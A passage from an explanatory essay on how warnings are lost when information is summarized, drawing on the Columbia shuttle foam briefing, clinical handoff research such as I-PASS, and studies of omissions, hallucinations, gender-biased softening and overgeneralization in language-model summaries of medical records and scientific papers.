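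Rocha complained two days later that Ham had probably come away thinking all the work was finished. The transcript shows that McCormack had said the analysis was incomplete, just before "jumping to the conclusion of all that". McCormack corrected the impression on 27 January and reported that the completed analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue.

Other people received even less information. Ham and a colleague signed official minutes of the 24 January meeting that did not mention the foam. The night before the meeting, a flight director had told the crew by e-mail that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". According to the board, people in a hierarchy generally abbreviate and simplify information as they pass it up, and weak signals drop out of memos and presentations.

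### How much the slide mattered

By the time McCormack saw the slide, Ham had already made the most important decision, which was not to get pictures of the wing. Engineers and managers had made three separate requests for pictures, which the military could have taken from the ground or from space. On 22 January Ham stopped the effort, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but had not asked the team analysing the strike. The engineers then could not get pictures without proving that the shuttle was in danger, which they needed the pictures to do.

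One reason for refusing was a belief that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. NASA later studied two options at the board's request, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis and an improvised repair in orbit. The board thought such a plan might have brought the crew home.

Managers had also received plainer warnings than the one on the slide. On 22 January Ham asked by e-mail whether they could say that lost foam never threatened a flight. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, began his reply with "NO" and explained that foam damage could lead to structural failure on re-entry. He listed the leading-edge panels among the most critical areas.

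The same day, Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, wrote to another manager that a large enough piece of foam could destroy the shuttle if it hit one of about 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside, or 1 to 2% of them. This was the closest anyone came to describing a tail risk, though the percentage is not the probability of a disaster. Schomburg then predicted only a shallow gouge. According to the board's record, he gave only this reassuring opinion at the meeting on 24 January.

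Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, and the six of those before Columbia's had all landed safely. Each safe landing made foam look more like a maintenance problem. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" for this gradual redefinition of something abnormal as normal. Managers also worried about the schedule, since a serious foam problem would have delayed the next launch and the construction of the space station.

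Tufte thought PowerPoint was inherently unsuited to serious analysis. Readers disagreed in an online discussion that Tufte (2003) opened under the title *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*. One argued that the same faulty logic would have done as much harm in a Word document. Another rewrote the slide in a few clear bullet points, ending with a recommendation to find out the actual damage by any available means. A third asked for experiments comparing PowerPoint with other formats. Tufte replied that the board's experience was a "fairly clean test", but that test had no comparison group. The engineers' e-mails also count against blaming the software. Tufte found that 90% of them used ordinary sentences and paragraphs, but the board found that worried e-mails from engineers at two NASA centres never reached the management team.

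In later comments in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, Tufte put more weight on the thinking behind the slides. He estimated that failures of analysis on the ground accounted for about 1.3 of the shuttle programme's two fatal accidents, and pointed out that NASA's list of shuttle risks left them out.

The slide and the spoken summary may have had their clearest effect on 29 January, when William Readdy, a senior official, was considering an offer of military pictures of the shuttle. Because the management team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue, he decided to accept only if taking the pictures would not interfere with other work, and nobody took any.

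### Absent, or present and easy to miss

How the foam's size compared with the tests was easy to miss on the slide, and the spoken summary left it out. Someone with the slide could have found it by reading to the bottom, but Ham could have learned it at the meeting only by asking the right question. A check for atomic facts would catch the omission from McCormack's summary, but it would pass the slide, which contains the fact and both numbers. To find fault with the slide, a checker would have to check whether the title still made sense given the last line.

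McCormack mentioned the uncertainty but left out the most important reason for it, which was that the tool had never been tested on anything this big. "A lot of uncertainty" could describe almost any engineering estimate, but hearing the reason might have led a manager to ask for pictures.

On 23 January, the engineers discussed including a slide about their wish for pictures, but left it out after hearing that no pictures would be coming. Comparing McCormack's summary with the slides would not reveal this omission, because the request was missing from both. Team members later told investigators that they had feared ridicule if they spoke up. Rocha had written an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

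## What clinicians lose when they hand over patients

NASA's engineers briefed McCormack about the foam only once, so nobody can tell how often a briefing like theirs would lose its main point. Hospitals provide better evidence because clinicians pass on short summaries at every change of shift, and researchers can measure how much of the information reaches the next shift.

In a handoff, also called a handover or sign-out, one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another and explains, aloud or in writing, what is wrong with the patient, what still needs doing and, ideally, what might go wrong overnight. *Handoffs* (2008), a chapter in a US government handbook for nurses, reports that some nursing units transfer or discharge 40 to 70% of their patients every day. Staff compress the information to keep it manageable, and some of it is lost, which the chapter calls "funneling".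 Much of the loss is harmless because the next doctor can look things up in the chart, but a doctor who doesn't know about a rare complication has no reason to look for it.

### How often the most important item gets through

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied first-year doctors on the children's wards at the University of Chicago. After a handoff, they asked the outgoing intern to predict what information about each patient the incoming intern would list as important, and why. Then they asked the incoming intern for the actual list. In 52 interviews covering 72 patients, the item the outgoing intern considered most important was not successfully communicated 60% of the time, and the two interns disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. Both groups of interns still rated the quality of their handoffs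 highly.

The interns handed over patients in better conditions than many hospitals offer. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), they met in a dedicated room, supervised by more experienced doctors. They could also consult their written handoffs during the interviews, so poor memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The 60% figure measures whether two people agreed about what mattered. An incoming intern who left an item off the list may still have heard it, and might have remembered it when the patient got worse. Similarly, McCormack heard about the size of the foam but did not pass it on.

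Chang and colleagues attribute the interns' overconfidence to egocentric thinking, in which speakers overestimate how much of their meaning the listener has understood. An intern who has spent all night with a patient knows why a low sodium reading is worrying, and may not notice that they never explained it. A sender who feels understood sees no reason to repeat a warning or check that the listener took it in. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist on the team, told UChicago Medicine that people might expect high stakes to reduce such misunderstandings, but that "the opposite is true". The study had no low-stakes group for comparison, so it shows only that high stakes did not prevent the problem.

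Facts about a patient got through 38% of the time, tasks 65%, and "anticipatory guidance" (advice about what to do if something happens) 69%. "Her sodium is low" is a fact, while "if she becomes confused, check her sodium again" turns the same worry into guidance. However, the interns chose their own wording, so the guidance may have concerned matters that were easier to remember anyway. It also covered both routine overnight problems and rare, dangerous ones, so this is evidence about warnings in general.

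### Five handoffs in a row

A patient who stays in hospital for a few days goes through many handoffs, and information can be lost at each one. *Handoffs* describes an experiment in which Pothier and colleagues (2005) simulated five consecutive nursing handoffs of 12 fictional patients and compared three handoff methods. The experiment was a transmission chain, meaning each participant passed on only what the previous one supplied.

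| Method | Information retained across the five handoffs |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 0–26% |
| Speech, with note-taking | 31–58% |
| Speech, with a printed sheet about the patients | 96–100% |

In two of the five speech-only rounds, no information survived. Speech alone was also the only one of the three methods to introduce false details.

The printed sheet did well because it was passed from one person to the next unchanged, and nobody had to summarize it. But if the first nurse's sheet had no line for a warning, the fifth nurse could have received 100% of the information on it but no warning. *Handoffs* scores all the data together, so it doesn't show whether warnings were retained better or worse than room numbers.

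Real sheets also contain mistakes. *Handoffs* cites a study that found errors in 67% of doctors' sign-out sheets, including missing allergies and wrong medications. Set headings can help. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* reports an audit of doctors handing over injured patients. The share of data on the sheets rose from 73% to 93% after the hospital introduced a form with set headings, and the doctors did not know that anyone was reviewing their practice. A heading reminds the writer to include something, and a hospital can choose headings about danger.

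### I-PASS and its slot for what might happen

The best-known set of headings is I-PASS, which a group of researchers has developed since 2009. The name is an acronym of its five headings, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sets out for hospital staff in its guide, *Tool*. The table applies them to an invented patient, Mrs Okafor, who had her thyroid gland removed this afternoon. Bleeding after this operation occasionally presses on the windpipe, and the patient can suffocate unless somebody relieves the pressure quickly.

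| Item | What it requires | Mrs Okafor's handoff |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | A label: stable, "watcher" (someone who may get worse) or unstable | Stable |
| **P**atient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened and the treatment plan | Thyroid removed this afternoon without complications; eating and drinking |
| **A**ction list | Tasks, with times and the person responsible | Night doctor to check her calcium at 6 a.m. |
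| **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen and what to do about it | If her neck swells or her breathing becomes noisy, suspect bleeding. Call the surgeon and the anaesthetist at once, and open the wound at the bedside if she is struggling to breathe |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and repeats the main tasks | "Calcium at six. If her neck swells or she's noisy, I call you both, and I open the wound if she can't breathe" |

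Without the contingency plan, the rest of the handoff is still accurate. It describes a healthy woman who needs a blood test in the morning. If a nurse rings at 3 a.m. to report that Mrs Okafor's neck feels tight, a doctor from another specialty might prescribe a painkiller and return to sicker patients. The surgeon, who would know better, is asleep. Shahian writes in *I-PASS handover system*, a medical journal editorial, that unstructured handoffs often include the first three items, but that clinicians have not traditionally included contingency plans or had the receiver repeat the main points. On that account, the usual handoff for Mrs Okafor would omit the warning.

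Without the slot, the outgoing doctor has to decide whether the bleeding is worth mentioning, and leaving it out will almost always turn out fine because it probably won't happen. The slot requires the doctor to state what might happen to this patient, even when the patient is well. AHRQ says the purpose is to prepare staff for situations "they might not have considered before the handoff occurred". The outgoing doctor still has to think of the right complication, but the form's designers have already decided that a warning of this kind belongs in the summary, so its inclusion no longer depends on how important it seems at the end of a long shift.

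Anyone can also see when a heading has nothing under it, whereas noticing that an ordinary summary has left out a danger usually requires the source or some knowledge of the patient. In a study of I-PASS across several hospitals, the contingency item counted as complete if it contained either a plan or an explicit statement that the sender expected no problems, so a blank no longer meant that there was nothing to worry about.

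The slot protects only some parts of a warning. Mrs Okafor's plan includes the event, the signs that should prompt action and the response, but no probability, level of confidence or dissenting opinion. The night doctor can manage without those, because the right response to a swelling neck is the same whether the chance of bleeding was 1 in 50 or 1 in 500. The official in the dam example, who must decide how much to spend on a spillway gate, would need the probability.

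### Whether fewer patients came to harm

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. They collected data for six months, introduced the system over the next six, and then collected data again in the same months of the following year. Nurses searched patients' records and staff reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing when it had occurred.

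| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions reviewed | 5,516 | 5,224 |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per patient for the spoken handoff | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that better communication could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the nurses had become less thorough. Written contingency plans became significantly more common at all nine hospitals, and spoken ones at seven. Spoken handoffs took almost exactly as long as before, even with the extra items.

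The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, so something else may have improved over the same period. The nurses looking for errors also knew which period they were in. Two hospitals improved their handoffs but had somewhat higher error rates afterwards, though neither increase was statistically significant.

Starmer and colleagues also can't say how much of the benefit came from the contingency slot, because the doctors received other help too. They attended a two-hour workshop and practised with role-play, senior colleagues watched them and gave feedback, and posters encouraged them to keep using the system. Diagnostic errors, where warnings about what to look for might plausibly help most, fell by about a third, but medication errors, the largest group, did not fall significantly.

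Later studies have mostly confirmed that clinicians will use I-PASS and that their handoffs become more complete. The effect on patients is much less certain. Shahian describes a project at 16 hospitals in which staff reported 27% fewer adverse events, but staff reports are weaker evidence than independent reviews. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine items were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

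Six children's intensive care units in Argentina tested I-PASS more rigorously between 2018 and 2019. The units switched to it at different, randomly chosen times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Handoffs improved, but the rate of preventable harm was the same with and without I-PASS, at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The margin of error ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a useful benefit remains possible. In a trial with the same design in eight American intensive care units, clinicians less often felt that a poor handoff had left them unprepared, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner.

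Shahian defends I-PASS despite these results. He argues that intensive care units are already unusually careful, which leaves less room for improvement, and that staff waiting their turn to adopt the new method may start copying it early. Communication is also only one of many influences on patients' outcomes. These explanations are reasonable, but someone could use them to excuse almost any disappointing trial. He also acknowledges that only the system's developers had measured improvements in patients' outcomes. There is therefore a stronger case that the contingency slot gets warnings into a handoff than that it prevents harm.

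### Empty phrases and receivers who don't act

A required contingency plan is meant to protect warnings from overconfident senders, but it works only if clinicians include it. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 handoffs by paediatric trainees who were already using the I-PASS format. The most common lapse was a missing contingency plan, in 12 of the 38, even though 67% of the trainees felt very or fairly confident about their sign-outs.

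Software can enforce a required answer more reliably than a poster can. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes maintaining compliance as the system's most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A hospital could require the same heading in machine-written clinical summaries. However, a program that rejects blank fields can't easily check whether the text entered is useful.

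"Call if concerned" would fill the contingency slot for Mrs Okafor without telling the night doctor that a tight feeling in her neck is a reason for concern. "No problems expected" would count as complete under the rule in the 2014 study, and it would be true on most nights, so a tired doctor could write it for every patient on the ward and rarely be found wrong. Something similar already happens elsewhere in the form. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *reducing medical errors in patient handoffs* reports that Ngo, a doctor there, saw trainees sometimes treat the written handoff as "a tally of what's been going on" when the next doctor needed them to think ahead.

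The average written handoff in the 2014 study covered about 13 patients. If clinicians filled in every field for each one, a reader could overlook the contingency plan for a blocked windpipe among a dozen others, mostly about fever or pain. The "watcher" label helps with patients who already look fragile, but Mrs Okafor looks well.

The final item in I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points, is meant to correct the overconfidence that Chang and colleagues found. Pilots and soldiers routinely repeat critical messages, but doctors seldom do so unprompted. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, every participant asked questions about a standardized handoff, but only one summed up what they had heard, and only for one patient. Structuring the handoff alone improves memory modestly. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue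 Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* tested a different set of headings with ambulance crews, and 15 minutes after a handoff the receiving doctors remembered 16% more key information than they had before the change.

A clinician taking over who can repeat the contingency plan perfectly at 8 p.m. still has to recognize the swelling at 3 a.m., believe that it matters, and leave another patient to deal with it. Starmer and colleagues recorded whether handoffs included contingency plans and how many errors followed, but not whether anyone carried out a plan when the event occurred. At NASA, Linda Ham had Lambert Austin's plain written warning about foam damage and still did not ask for pictures of the wing.

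## AI summaries of patient records

Hospitals now use language models to write several kinds of patient summary. A chart-review tool condenses earlier clinicians' notes before a visit. A drafting tool writes the discharge summary when a patient goes home, which tells the next doctor what happened and what still needs doing. An "ambient scribe" records a consultation and turns it into a note. These models work only from the record or a recording of the conversation, whereas a doctor who writes a contingency plan for the night shift has usually met the patient. In ordinary use, a clinician is responsible for checking the result.

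Researchers have checked AI summaries of patient records for omissions and false statements, but they have mostly looked at clinical content in general rather than at warnings about unlikely, severe events. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the studies are a better guide to the kinds of error than to current error rates.

### More omissions than inventions

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected written comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health who tried a chart-review tool built into the hospital's record system. The comments covered 147 summaries. Praise was the most common kind of comment, appearing 71 times. Physicians reported missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times, and hallucinations or other false statements only 5 times. These counts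 don't measure error rates, and physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, which in one case left room for just two notes. Later models accept far more text, but that would not necessarily have helped the patient whose summary left out an assessment for a kidney transplant, because the assessment was mentioned in one of the notes the tool summarized.

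One of the false statements softened a warning by describing a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "moderate" where the cardiology note had "severe". (Kahl and colleagues' discussion can be read as reporting the reverse, but the physician's comment is clear.) A doctor who reads "moderate" may delay treatment that a severe narrowing needs, and nothing in the sentence would prompt them to check the original note.

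Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) did a more systematic check in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency doctors in training compared each summary with its note. They counted an inaccuracy if the summary contradicted the note, a hallucination if it added something the note did not contain, and an omission if it left out something they thought relevant.

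| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Both models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date. The pattern is still interesting because GPT-4 made far fewer false statements than the other model but left out relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were much shorter, at about 235 words compared with 370, which may partly explain the omissions.

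Many of the omissions were minor, but others concerned dangers, including a possible Tylenol overdose, a known blood clot in the lung and a report of a suspicious injury. A senior emergency physician scored all 122 of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which harm could be permanent. Two of these were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. In the third error, GPT-4 filled a gap where private information had been removed and attributed a migraine patient's symptoms to a probable stroke.

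In seven of the hallucinations, GPT-4 added "return precautions" (warnings about when to come back to hospital) to summaries of notes that contained none. Williams and colleagues counted these as errors, although they thought such additions were often appropriate. A model can add a standard warning and still omit a specific one that the doctor wrote.

### Items that physicians also leave out

An omission may matter less if doctors would have left out the same thing. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, examined this at a hospital in Seoul, using a small model they trained on the hospital's emergency records. Six physicians each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first unaided and then by editing the model's drafts. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention. For the six cases with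 omissions, the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of their 36 unaided notes (58%).

Song and colleagues reasonably infer from this that the missing items had low salience, but their further conclusion that the items were not critical to safety doesn't follow. The physicians typically spent about 70 seconds on an unaided note, and clinicians in a hurry also leave contingency plans out of handoffs. The developers designed the model to write notes as similar as possible to emergency physicians' notes, so it may have reproduced the physicians' habits.

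Shared omissions are also hard to correct, because a physician who would not have thought to mention an item is unlikely to add it to a draft that lacks it. False statements are easier to catch. The only fabrication in the Seoul drafts was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

### How often, and how badly

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, assessed how often errors occurred separately from how much harm they could do. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health volunteered to use an ambient scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians graded 356 of these notes, usually on the day of the visit. For each error, they estimated the potential harm if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

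| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that scored 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. The numbers are small, and each physician judged severity without a second opinion.

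Physicians gave a 4 to the omission of a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication, and a 5 to the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. They gave only a 2 to a note that said "take for one month" when the doctor had made continuing the drug depend on circumstances.

The pilot also shows how a total score can hide a dangerous error. Taylor and colleagues gave each note up to one point for each of the four types of error and deducted 0.2 for every step of severity:

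score = Σ (1 − 0.2 × severity), summed over the four types.

The median score was a perfect 4. But a note whose only error was an omission of the most severe kind would score 3.0, higher than the 2.8 for a note with three different errors of severity 2. A hospital that used the score to choose which notes to investigate would start with the note that had three errors.

In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, Wang and Wang (2026) warn that AI output can be good on average and still contain serious errors. They cite a Japanese hospital where an AI tool cut the median time to write a rehabilitation summary from 23 minutes to 10 and staff found it easy to use, but 9 of 11 summaries in a safety check contained at least one error that a therapist had to verify. They propose "stop rules" that would apply however large the average benefit. For example, a hospital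 might suspend a tool if a statement about the wrong patient reached a signed discharge summary. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme.

### Why published error rates differ so widely

Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study such summaries. The rates vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count hallucinations differently.

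The lowest figure is a percentage of sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47%. Kahl and colleagues put the number of notes in that study at 450, which makes about 29 sentences each. If the errors fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

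1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

That is close to the 42% of summaries in which Williams and colleagues found a hallucination by GPT-4. Most of the large apparent difference between the two studies disappears when both count whole documents.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) notes that studies reporting hallucination rates of 15 to 35% typically used strict definitions that made no allowance for clinical inference. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a doctor mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, the model recorded the liver-related brain disorder that these suggest, and the raters called it a hallucination. The model also several times recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A hallucination count could treat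 each of these as one error, although wrongly recording a drug as given could lead the receiving hospital to withhold a dose.

Omissions are even harder to define because someone must decide what was important. Kahl and colleagues note that emergency physicians and family doctors want different information from the same chart, but the tool tested in their study used one fixed prompt for everyone.

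What a summary omits also depends on the length and location of its source. Williams and colleagues gave each model a single note of about 800 words, whereas a discharge summary may have to cover a week of notes by a dozen people. In a 2025 trial at a Stanford hospital, reported in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians found missing information in 25% of the summaries they reviewed. Some events happened after the tool wrote its overnight draft, and some test results were stored outside the notes it could read. In other cases the model had access to the information but did not prioritize it. A better model might fix the last problem, but the first two require changes to the hospital's systems.

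Some studies grade the raw draft, and others grade the clinician-edited version. Editing is often light. At UC Davis, among notes with available data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes untouched. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, all visible on the page. Editing can also remove content. In Seoul, raters scored the edited notes slightly lower for completeness than the model's drafts (4.23 vs. 4.34 out of 5).

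### The same needs in milder words

The clearest evidence of softening comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London borough, and made a second version of each that differed only in the person's gender. Four models then summarized both versions at six length limits. Because both versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

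Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender. Google's Gemma, released the same year, used more words about physical and mental health in summaries about men. It described men or their conditions as "complex" 167 times, compared with 105 for women, and used "despite" much more often for women, typically to say how well they were coping. The table shows excerpts from some paired summaries that Rickman selected.

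| Gemma's summary of the male version | Gemma's summary of the female version |
|---|---|
| A "serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | Her "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "Subsequent health complications" |
| "Unable to access the community" | "Able to manage her daily activities" despite mobility and memory problems |

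A check for false statements would pass the first summary in the right-hand column, because a broken neck bone is a healthcare need. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the sources and found only 18 cases among about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma had mostly left out the women's problems rather than invented problems for the men. A care manager with only Mrs Smith's summary would have no reason to suspect this, because the softening is visible only in comparison with the summary of an otherwise identical Mr Smith.

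Councils allocate care according to need, so milder wording could lead to a later visit or less help. Rickman did not test whether it changed any decisions. The records were also no more than 500 words long and described needs that people already had rather than unlikely disasters. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, and the other two dated from 2019. Still, a model that turns a fractured neck into "healthcare needs" could make a doctor's warning about what might happen next just as vague. The result for Llama 3 suggests the problem is avoidable, and that a hospital can't assume one model is safe because another is.

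### Where AI drafts match or beat physicians

Physicians' summaries also have faults, and AI drafts often compare well with them. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. They rated the AI and physician summaries about equally for overall quality. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, and they averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the physicians' summaries. Errors that could have caused permanent harm were about equally common, with six in the AI summaries and five in the physicians'.

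Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found a similar trade-off at a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, each with one written by a physician and one by GPT-4o without human editing. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but the AI summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness.

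In other studies AI did better on completeness. Song and colleagues' raters rated the model's drafts more complete than the physicians' unaided notes. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors edited drafts by a model and by physicians. The edited AI drafts were more complete but contained slightly more invented content. Similarly, in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes, the scribe scored higher for thoroughness and a little lower for accuracy. However, in the older *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, which covered the kind of document most likely to contain a warning for the next shift, AI scored lower on both completeness and patient safety.

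Most of these ratings would not reveal the loss of a single important warning. Mehri and colleagues' raters did not have the full patient record, so they could spot an omission only if the other summary mentioned the item or the text had an obvious gap. Because the scores were added together, a high score for brevity could also offset missing content. Although the AI and physician summaries had equal totals, both reviewers said they would not trust the AI summary in nine cases, while they never both rejected the physician's. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nine of those lacked the patient's management plan.

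One possible cause is that GPT-4o varied the length of its summaries less than physicians did. In the Dutch study, physicians wrote between 40 and 966 words, depending on the patient and the writer, while GPT-4o wrote between 68 and 176. Its summary of even a long and complicated stay would have been at most 176 words, though Mehri and colleagues did not examine whether rare complications were omitted first.

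Sample size is another limit. In the Stanford trial, physicians judged that 88 of 100 summaries posed no potential for harm and that none was likely to cause severe harm or death. Even if 3% of all such summaries were capable of causing severe harm, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that a sample of 100 contained none of them.

### No separate count of rare dangers

None of these evaluations identified the unlikely, severe risks in the source records and counted how many reached the summaries. The harm scales used at UC Davis and in San Francisco rate how bad an error could be once somebody has found it, so they don't show how often a model keeps the serious warnings in a record. At UC Davis, seven of the 356 notes had an omission that scored 4 or 5. The scribe would have missed about 2% of such dangers if 300 of those visits had included one, but half if only 14 had.

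The scales also don't separate likelihood from severity. Suppose a model summarized the chart of Mrs Okafor, the thyroid patient, and left out the surgeon's warning about bleeding. One reviewer might score the omission 7 because she could die, and another might score it 1 because she almost certainly won't. The published average would not show that one reviewer had rated severity and the other likelihood.

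Safety research is scarce in this field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analysed risks to patients. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 AI summaries with hospital records and saw room for improvement in capturing rare diseases, but the paper gives no rate. A rare disease also differs from an unlikely event, because a patient who has the disease has it for certain.

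The closest thing to a separate count of lost warnings comes from speech recognition. According to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, software in psychiatric settings missed about one in five terms related to depression and made even more errors on statements about self-harm. These were errors in transcription, not summarization, but an ambient scribe that writes from a transcript can't include a warning that is missing from it.

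## AI summaries of scientific studies

Readers of a scientific study have to decide how far its findings apply to people outside the group studied. Researchers help them by stating limits, such as who took part, what dose they received and how long the study lasted. A summary that omits these limits presents the finding as more general than the source does, which is called overgeneralization. This kind of overstatement can exaggerate a danger, but it can just as easily hide one when the finding is that a treatment is safe.

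### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Three of the models also summarized 100 full papers on clinical studies.

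Coders marked a text as "generalized" if its results contained a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no word such as "many" or "75%", so "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. The present tense counts because changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" extends the claim from the people in the study to anyone who might take the drug. A recommendation counts because it goes further than describing what happened.

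| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (Llama 3.3) |
| To the present tense | Drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats a day | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
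| To a recommendation | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" to prevent further heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for heart patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The coffee example shows how overgeneralization can weaken a warning. The researchers found no significant excess of premature heartbeats in the people they tested, and the summary turned this into a general reassurance. Similarly, Llama 3.3's summary described the diabetes drug dulaglutide as "effective and safe" for young people, although the researchers' conclusion did not address safety. They concluded that, at two specific doses, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index.

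Such reassurance is most misleading about rare harms. A drug trial can be too small to reveal them, as was the sample of 100 summaries in the Stanford trial. If 300 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be nearly 1 in 100, but someone who reads "the drug is safe" may think that risk has been ruled out. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count safety claims separately, so their results concern lost caveats in general.

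### How often the models did it

The models received one of three prompts. The first only asked for a summary. The second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts and their summaries contained a generalized conclusion. A dash means no test was done.

| Writer | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
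|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

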